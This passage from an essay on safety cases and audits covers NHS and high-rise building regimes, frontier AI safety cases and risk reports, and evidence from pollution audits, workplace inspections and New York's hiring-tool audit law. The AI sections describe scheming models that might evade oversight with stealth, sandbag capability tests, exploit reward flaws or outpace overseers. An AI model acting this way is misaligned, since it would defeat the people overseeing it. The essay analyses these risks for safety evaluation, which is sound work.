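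The Health Foundation, a British charity, also paid for clinical teams in the National Health Service to write safety cases for particular kinds of care. Elisa Liberati and colleagues evaluated the results, using 143 interviews and 13 of the finished safety cases. Writing them helped teams find hazards, including some that had been hidden, but took a lot of skilled time that the hospitals could barely spare. Staff could not fix everything they found, and some hazards seemed beyond even the hospital board's control. Senior managers had to choose between addressing a hazard identified in a safety case and one that had already hurt somebody.

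This supports the view that a written argument can improve judgement. It is better evidence than the Vectra review because the researchers read the documents as well as asking about them. It does not show that patients came to less harm, because a team can identify a hazard, making its safety case more accurate, and still be unable to remove it from the ward.

### High-rise buildings in England

England now requires safety cases for occupied residential buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. An official review recommended them for high-rise housing after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people, and the Building Safety Act 2022 made them compulsory. The landlord or other responsible owner must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, take reasonable steps to control them, and explain all this in a safety case report. In April 2024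 the Building Safety Regulator began calling in buildings for assessment, starting with those it thought most dangerous. It planned to assess more than 12,000 in about five years.

Like the Nimrod, many of these buildings are decades old, with incomplete drawings and a long history of alterations. Two York researchers advised Haddon-Cave that reconstructing the safety case somebody should have written when the system was new was counter-productive. They thought people assessing an old system should look for present hazards and decide which to fix first. An owner who follows that advice will spend less on searching for the original plans and more on opening up walls. Residents are in much the same position as the engineers at Kinloss, since they know which fire doors do not close. The Act requires owners to consult them, but an owner can still buy the report from a consultant who never meets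 the residents.

The regime is too new, and serious fires are too rare, for deaths to show whether it works. Researchers could instead compare buildings just above the 18-metre threshold with similar ones just below it, whose owners have ordinary fire-safety duties but need no safety case, and count the serious defects found and repaired in each group. They couldn't attribute any difference to safety cases alone, because owners above the threshold also face registration and tighter control of building work. The government further complicated the comparison in January 2026 by moving the regulator out of the HSE into a new body.

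### What a proper test would need

Habli and colleagues argue that a fair test would compare safety cases with another use of the same effort, because a company could have spent the money on something else. They consider a comparison with doing nothing pointless. In their example, one aircraft software team would write a structured safety case, another would keep a detailed log of hazards, and a third would produce the documents that the industry's software standard already requires. Researchers would observe and interview each team to find out how well it understood the ways its software could cause an accident, and then count safety incidents over five years of operation.

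Habli and colleagues expect the value of a more rigorous argument to depend on the system. It might add almost nothing for ordinary braking software, which engineers understand well, and a great deal for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along a taxiway. A study that averaged the two could easily miss both results.

Nobody seems to have run such a test. Few companies would pay to certify the same system three times, and many keep their safety cases secret. Regulators usually impose the duty on a whole industry, so there is no comparable group without it. It is also unclear how different the groups would be. One engineer in a mailing-list discussion called *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to both kinds of regulator.

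Rae suggested smaller, much cheaper experiments to test which kinds of error reviewers catch, whether setting out the argument helps them, and how their performance changes if they expect the system to be safe. For instance, two groups of engineers could review the same safety case, in which several hazards are left open and one is badly misjudged. Only one group would be told beforehand that the aircraft had flown safely for 30 years. Rae also proposed that people on opposite sides of the dispute design such experiments together, so that neither side could easily dismiss the result.

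## Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI

AI developers have adopted the safety case without waiting for such a test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their published frameworks, but few complete examples are public. DeepMind published one in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic publishes risk reports built in a similar way. Outsiders have examined both at length, and their reviews are some of the best evidence so far on whether a written argument about an AI model is useful to critics.

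### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence supports them. Suppose the safety lead spends a day trying to get past her filter and fails 200 times. She might claim that nobody outside the company will manage it either, and offer the 200 failures as evidence. In her argument, she has to explain why one employee's failures reveal much about what thousands of strangers could do with more time and different tricks. As with the insulin pump, engineers split a large claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument, until they can support each of the smallest claims directly with evidence.

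Some AI safety cases give evidence for a claim without arguing why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues found a published example, where the claim was that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. If the safety lead did this, a critic could see her 200 failures but would have to guess why she found them reassuring.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that the model would be unable to act on such aims. They did not try to show that it had none, which is much harder.

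The argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight unnoticed, and DeepMind thought the model would need as much of it as the most skilled humans have. Situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is, where it is running and who is watching, and a basic level would be enough. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. It follows from these premises that the model cannot cause severe harm, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to dispute a premise.

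DeepMind supported the first premise mainly by analogy, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed at sabotage. For the second, it relied on tests in which the model mostly did badly at tasks that require stealth or situational awareness.

### The outside review

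*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six outsiders. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the group. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, a co-author of the paper, developed with Rushby. The method requires a reason for every step in the argument and a search for defeaters. Whoever writes the case must then resolve each defeater, or estimate the risk it leaves and openly accept that risk. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

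The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" and, in another paper, had left the threshold for society to decide. They could not assess the claim without a definition, so they adopted their own: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind had also not described the system it was calling safe. Employees use a model together with tools, memory, access to company software, and people or programs that check its output. The reviewers drew a diagram of a likely system with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the model itself. Other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model with little situational awareness might learn where it is running and what it can reach from its instructions or from a document it retrieves. The reviewers could not tell who would use the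 system either, because the case covered "internal deployment", which might mean DeepMind's own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not specify what result would show it had lapsed sooner. The reviewers found this especially worrying because DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities the case assumed were missing. These abilities, such as planning creatively and understanding what other people believe, make an assistant more useful but also better able to deceive.

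Finally, the reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a release. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cited it, but other documents described this part of DeepMind's framework as exploratory. If the paper was only research, some of the criticism is rather severe, because the reviewers applied the standards they would expect for a high-stakes deployment. They said the gaps were typical of the field and that DeepMind had been unusually open about its reasoning.

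### Two accidents and the first premise

The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary checks failed, and neither accident required stealth.

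Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so CrowdStrike is a much better counterexample. A defender of the premise could also reply that accidents get past checks because nobody involved is acting suspiciously, whereas a scheming model would have something to hide. But the model would need only enough stealth to make a deliberate fault look like an ordinary mistake, which is far less than the premise requires.

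The rest of the support for the premise was weak. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. One of the two papers that DeepMind cited on the need for situational awareness also described failures that do not require it, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in its reward.

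The reviewers thought the second premise was stronger, at least in a narrow form. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model was not reliably stealthy or situationally aware on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in actual use. Most of the awareness tasks involved configuration settings and ran within a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks in a system with memory.

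### How small doubts add up

A safety case can be fairly convincing at every step and still leave a lot of doubt overall. The following figures are invented to illustrate this and are not an estimate of the risk from Gemini.

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. She is also 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. The second premise is true if the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If her two doubts are independent, the chance that the model has both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so she can be 99% sure of the second premise.

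However, both sets of tests would mislead her if the model had deliberately done badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of this, and that it would make both results worthless, her confidence in the second premise falls to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. The two branches share this weakness, so they back each other up less than they seemed to. The guidance the reviewers followed discourages either-or arguments because a case often needs both halves to be convincing.

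She also has to believe that the system employees use is no more capable than the model DeepMind tested, and that the case still holds for the next version. Say that she is 95% sure of each. If all these doubts are independent, her confidence that the whole argument holds is:

0.90 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.76

There is therefore about a 24% chance that the argument fails somewhere, although she was at least 90% sure of each step. If the doubts overlap completely, the chance is only 10%, the size of the largest doubt. It cannot be more than 26%, their sum. These figures are the chance that the safety case does not rule out harm in the way intended. They are not the chance of severe harm, because the model might have no tendency to scheme.

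### What the review methods added

Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers like these. Two of the reviewers weighed the test results using confirmation theory, which asks whether a result would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. They judged the probabilities too subjective to report, and decided that the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. The exercise made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they described its outputs as "not directly useful". They also didn't rate their confidence in the case as a whole, since that makes little sense until its authors have dealt with the defeaters.

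The reviewers got more from writing counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a system is not safe enough. In one, they argued that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. In another, they argued that people checking an AI's work get tired, trust machines too readily and cannot keep up with the volume. They also recommend that outsiders list the ways a system could cause harm before seeing the developer's list, so that it does not limit their thinking.

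It is less clear how much the formal method contributed. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, and between them they noticed many of the problems they later set out in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. A few experts might therefore have found in an afternoon a good part of what the team found in three months, though they would probably have explained it less precisely.

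DeepMind had itself identified ten of the 20 defeaters in the review's list, including the risk that a model could act too fast for its overseers. This also complicates the worry about confirmation bias, because DeepMind's researchers could see weaknesses in their own argument. But they did not estimate how much risk those weaknesses left, or explain why that risk was acceptable.

### Anthropic's risk reports

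DeepMind's case makes one argument about one kind of harm. Anthropic's risk reports cover several threats and combine several lines of defence. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims. The first, like DeepMind's, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Later ones are that hidden misalignment is unlikely and that, if it existed, the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. If one of these defences fails, another may still hold, provided that they do not share a weakness. Another claim is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. The section also lists its own limitations. Claude, the family of models being assessed, reviewed the assessment, and the section includes that review.

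*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report for security specialists, points out that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but had changed his mind, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it could have kept quiet. He added the condition that it must not be leaving out the worst of them.

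### METR's reviews

Readers who want to know whether that condition holds have depended largely on METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first was a pilot report on the danger of Claude models sabotaging work in ways that might later lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A second report covered the same danger from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR described the report's evidence as generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

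METR was much harsher in May 2026 about a section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small, and its questions too crude, to reveal much about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

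In the same review, METR warned that Anthropic had overlooked an important possibility, that AI might considerably speed up AI research long before it could do the research by itself. Six months later, METR's dispute with the August report was mainly about this.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version that METR read, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

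Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's defence, its central estimate was below a factor of two, and it thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But it privately considered it plausible that it had passed the threshold, while a reader of its public report would have thought it had not. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

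METR discovered the understatement because it had both the public and internal reports; nobody could have found it from the public report alone. The terms of METR's access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions.

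### What redaction hid

METR published its review of the August report alongside a larger study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

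Readers could check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The remaining evidence included an index combining many test scores. According to Brinsa, the index had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, but different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only the index could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

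Most of the evidence that made METR more confident was redacted. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the study, notes that the redacted material included METR's reasons for believing that AI was responsible for most of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redaction of an analysis of what might slow progress. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

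Anthropic handled the redactions roughly as Barrett and colleagues recommend. They think a developer with legitimate secrets should say that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. METR could say when Anthropic had removed something important, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. By O'Neill's standard for placing trust well, readers could trace the conclusion to a particular source but could not check it. METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than they should.

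METR also has no power to impose consequences. In Bovens's terms, it could question and judge Anthropic, but any penalty would have to come from people who had not seen the evidence METR saw. Congress has power over the company, and Mowshowitz wants it to demand the full report.

### Whether AI companies should write safety cases

Much of the argument for using safety cases in AI comes from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that started a research programme on them the same year. Supporters like that a safety case requires the developer to explain why a model is safe, so outsiders don't have to prove it is dangerous. The argument can also change as the technology does. Buhl and colleagues admitted that there was "still little clarity" about what such cases would look like, so researchers at the institute have written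 sketches, including one for the claim that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. A sketch may be useful even if nobody can complete it, because it shows which evidence is missing.

The DeepMind review supports at least part of this. The reviewers could challenge the comparison with employees because DeepMind had written it down as a step in an argument. If DeepMind had published only the test scores, the reviewers would have had to guess why the company found them reassuring.

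Feakins and colleagues also favour safety cases, but think AI researchers have adopted the name but little of the practice. Like Bishop and Bloomfield, they want engineers to begin the case along with the design, whereas AI researchers have mostly written about whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, whose safety depends on many design decisions as well as on passing tests. A case started at release would come too late to influence similar decisions about an AI model, such as whether to change its training data to limit what it learns about weapons, or to avoid a design that would make its reasoning unreadable.

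Feakins and colleagues also criticise one group of AI researchers for implying that a company's culture and training matter to a safety case only for less capable systems. They think these probably matter more for more capable systems, because the harder a system is to understand, the more its safety depends on the people running it. Barrett and colleagues similarly argued in one of their counter-cases that tests of a model cannot justify its use without evidence about how the company works.

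Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods those industries use. The criticism is fair, but the evidence that those methods prevent accidents is weak, as Habli, a co-author, has acknowledged elsewhere. The Nimrod's engineers had a list of hazards, and the aircraft was still lost. Following established practice more closely would probably improve AI safety cases, but it would not show that they work.

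Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that if AI progress is fast, companies are unlikely to write safety cases rigorous enough to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low, and unlikely to stop if they can't. He also thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a reasonable answer to his concern about epistemic effects, but it does not address his doubts about what companies will do if progress is fast.

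Events since then have mostly strengthened the first. The outside review of DeepMind's case took three months, nearly as long as DeepMind expected the case to remain valid. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because competitors were not pausing. Progress has also been faster than Greenblatt predicted. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. On the other hand, Anthropic has kept publishing long risk reports while its research accelerated, which is more than Greenblatt's argument might have led one to expect. These reports are not the demanding documents he had in mind, because they do not try to prove that the risk is negligible.

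### Effects on decisions

No AI company appears to have publicly said that a safety case or risk report stopped or delayed a release. DeepMind's paper came out in May 2025, about six weeks after Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone. The tests behind the paper may have influenced the release, but the argument was published too late to do so.

METR's reviews seem to have changed what Anthropic wrote. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of the report on Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to publish something close to the second. It also expected changes to the February risk report after its criticisms of the survey. By then Opus 4.6 had been in use for months and Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not apply to the new model because the risk report had not covered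 it.

The closest thing to a changed decision came in November. In the week that METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for acceleration. On 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. METR had been working with the company since August and may have influenced this judgement. But Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models, and did not credit the review.

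## Whether audits find problems and change conduct

One filing is weak evidence of whether outside checks change what companies do, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have told its investors if METR had never seen its data. To find out, researchers have to compare organisations that face a check with similar ones that face none, or a different one. Economists have done this for pollution audits in India and safety inspections in the United States, but AI audits are too new for studies that rigorous.

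### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year to visit three times, measure their air emissions and wastewater, and send a report to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, could take on at most 15 plants a year, and could not stay with one plant for more than three years. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings.

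Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. Auditors and factory managers admitted that a plant could buy one for $200 or $300, far less than the measurements cost. The regulator's staff thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed up on them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants, mostly textile factories, to the new system for two years.

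| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, $900 in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

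For the repeat measurements, or back-checks, staff from engineering colleges turned up unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent them to a sample of plants audited under the ordinary rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of chimneys at those plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

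Under the new system, in which plants did not choose or pay their auditors, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a modest difference relative to how widely plants vary. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

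The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. The manager of a slightly dirty plant therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. In Bovens's terms, the experiment gave the regulator a truthful account, and conduct changed where consequences were likely.

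Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so they cannot tell how much each change contributed. The bonuses may have mattered, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped just as the bonuses began. But the parts probably depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks. Even with back-checks, she would want a reputation for leniency if the plant decided whether to rehire her. Some false reporting continued under the new system, and two years was too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant.

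The annual audits in the FRONTIER Act would resemble Gujarat's ordinary system more than its reformed one, because the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who wants next year's contract would have much the same reason to be lenient as one in Gujarat. A large audit firm might worry more about its reputation than a small one charging a few hundred dollars. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help, but think recent American experience shows that it does not keep reports reliable without oversight.

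### More inspections, but little more compliance

The same economists ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, using the government's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the regulator doubled its rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be cited for breaking pollution standards, according to an earlier version of the paper. But they complied only slightly more often.

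Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. In their simulation based on the experiment, inspections the regulator had targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

This strengthens the case for professional judgement. The experiment was meant to bring every chosen plant up to the prescribed minimum number of visits, but the regulator already had some idea of which plants to visit. Its information was still poor, and better monitoring would have helped it choose. Illinois requires an audit of every frontier developer each year, whatever the developer is doing. This ensures that none is missed, but an auditor with a limited budget might learn more from three visits to a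 company that has just had a serious incident than from one visit each to three companies that have not.

### Random safety inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency picked some firms in dangerous industries at random and inspected them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The reduction in injuries appeared to last at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the researchers found no sign that they lost jobs or sales.

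The researchers counted workers' compensation claims because they could not rely on the firms' own injury records. An inspection gives nobody a new reason to file a claim, but it can change how many injuries a firm records. American employers have to keep a log of injuries, and inspectors often find it incomplete and tell the firm to improve it. Recorded injuries can therefore go up even when an inspection makes a workplace safer. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) gave the example of very large factories in the late 1980s, whose reported injury rates more than doubled after the regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

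The number of incidents AI companies report can be a misleading measure of whether audits work. After a good audit, a company might start recording near misses that its engineers used to mention only to each other, so its reported incidents would rise even as its practices improved.

The California study has a weakness that isn't apparent from its title. The agency chose firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The U.S. Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the paper, rated the evidence as moderate for this reason, though it thought the inspections were at least partly responsible for the improvement.

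A larger study of a federal programme avoided the problem because the researchers knew which workplaces had been in the lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces. Those picked for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces picked and visited about a quarter of those not picked within three years anyway. In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also calculate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice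 as many injuries, which fits what happened in Gujarat.

### Audits of safety management systems

Auditing whether a frontier developer has followed its own framework is most like auditing a safety management system in another industry. Such an audit covers a company's policies, procedures and records, whereas an inspector might measure smoke or look for an unguarded saw. There are no experiments on these audits comparable to those on inspections. Most of the evidence comes from critics, case studies and accident investigations, and it is much less encouraging than the evidence on inspections.

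In *Weighing the Pig Never Made It Heavier*, their 2011 critique of such audits, the Australian researchers Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe found that companies produced paperwork for its own sake and that auditors often lacked independence or competence. They also thought scoring audits caused problems. For example, a site manager whose bonus depends on getting 85% has good reason to argue with the auditor over two marks and little reason to mention a hazard the auditor missed. Blewett and O'Keeffe were more hopeful about audits that involve the workforce.

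In *Audit masquerade*, Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae examined 327 corrective actions that auditors had recommended to companies. They concluded that audits provide "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". Bateman, writing for the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarised the finding as a failure to detect the weak signals that warn of disaster. One possible reason is that auditors can more easily recommend a fix for an unsigned form than for operators who no longer take an alarm seriously.

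*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines what investigators mean when they blame an accident partly on poor auditing. Any such criticism implies a claim about what a better audit would have done.

The 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off most of Victoria's gas for about two weeks. Six months earlier, a team from Exxon, the parent company, had audited the safety management system and given it good marks. The audit did not reveal that the oldest part of the plant, where the explosion happened, had never had the systematic hazard study that Esso had planned for it. The implication is that a better team would have asked for the study, discovered that it did not exist, and made Esso carry it out.

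Accident reports are a biased source on whether audits work. Investigators already know which question the auditors should have asked, and no one investigates the accidents that audits prevented. The reports can show how audits fail, but not how often.

The Exxon team may have been honest. The auditors in Gujarat who made up readings must have known that their reports were worthless, but auditors who check documents conscientiously may believe they have checked the plant. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use "probative blindness" for cases where a safety activity reassures people without good grounds. Bjelle and Sydnes, in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, found a mismatch of this kind in a Norwegian case study. The companies relied mainly on workers' experience to manage safety and wrote little down, while the auditors concentrated on formal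 documents.

### Checking conditions and checking documents

An inspector who finds an unguarded saw has found a danger and can order the employer to fit a guard, and anyone can check later whether it is there. An auditor who finds a well-written procedure for guarding saws still has to assume that people follow it and that it works. If she finds no procedure, the obvious remedy is to write one, which may not make the saw any safer.

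Auditors who inspect conditions can still report false results. The ordinary auditors in Gujarat were supposed to take physical measurements, but they reported false ones because the plants paid them. California's inspectors worked for the government, could fine the employer, and did not depend on it for their next job, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from examining machines and how much from their independence and powers. A fairer comparison would have equally independent and powerful inspectors check documents at some firms and conditions at others.

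Inspections can also miss problems in how an organisation works. Unguarded saws injure people fairly often and are easy to see, but the inspectors who visited the Piper Alpha oil platform missed the poor communication between its shifts. Finding that kind of weakness requires studying how the organisation works, including its records. The most useful audit would probably start with a document and then check on site whether it was true. On Piper Alpha, an auditor could have picked a permit and asked the night shift whether they had seen it.

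If an AI company's safety lead has written that a filter blocks dangerous answers, an auditor can easily check by trying fifty dangerous requests herself. But if the audit covers only whether the company followed its framework, she may stop once she has confirmed that someone filled in the required document.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require audits of commercial AI tools. Enforcement began in July 2023. Employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

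The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest share. If a tool passes 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median.

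Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and legally keep using the tool under that law, though it might be sued under others. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. It also does not show how well the tool identifies suitable people, since a program that chose applicants at random would get a ratio close to 1.

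The audit may not describe the employer's own applicants. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit based on other companies' data, and if nobody has enough real data, the auditor can use test data. This makes sense for a firm that hires three people a year, but readers may learn little from the published figure about what happened to the people who applied there.

Employers also have a good deal of freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's output is the only thing the employer considers, counts for more than any other factor, or can override a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. A company whose recruiters look at the score and then at the CV can decide that the score is one factor among several. It does not have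 to disclose this decision or show that its recruiters ever disagree with the score.

For a 2024 paper, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues tested how this worked by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules. They used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a website doesn't reveal whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

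Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they had no duty to publish. Something similar seems to have happened in Gujarat, where around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the evidence suggests that these plants were especially dirty. When companies can choose whether to take part, the published audits may make a whole industry look better than it is.

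In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City had enforced its law on automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software turned them down, so few are likely to complain. The comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

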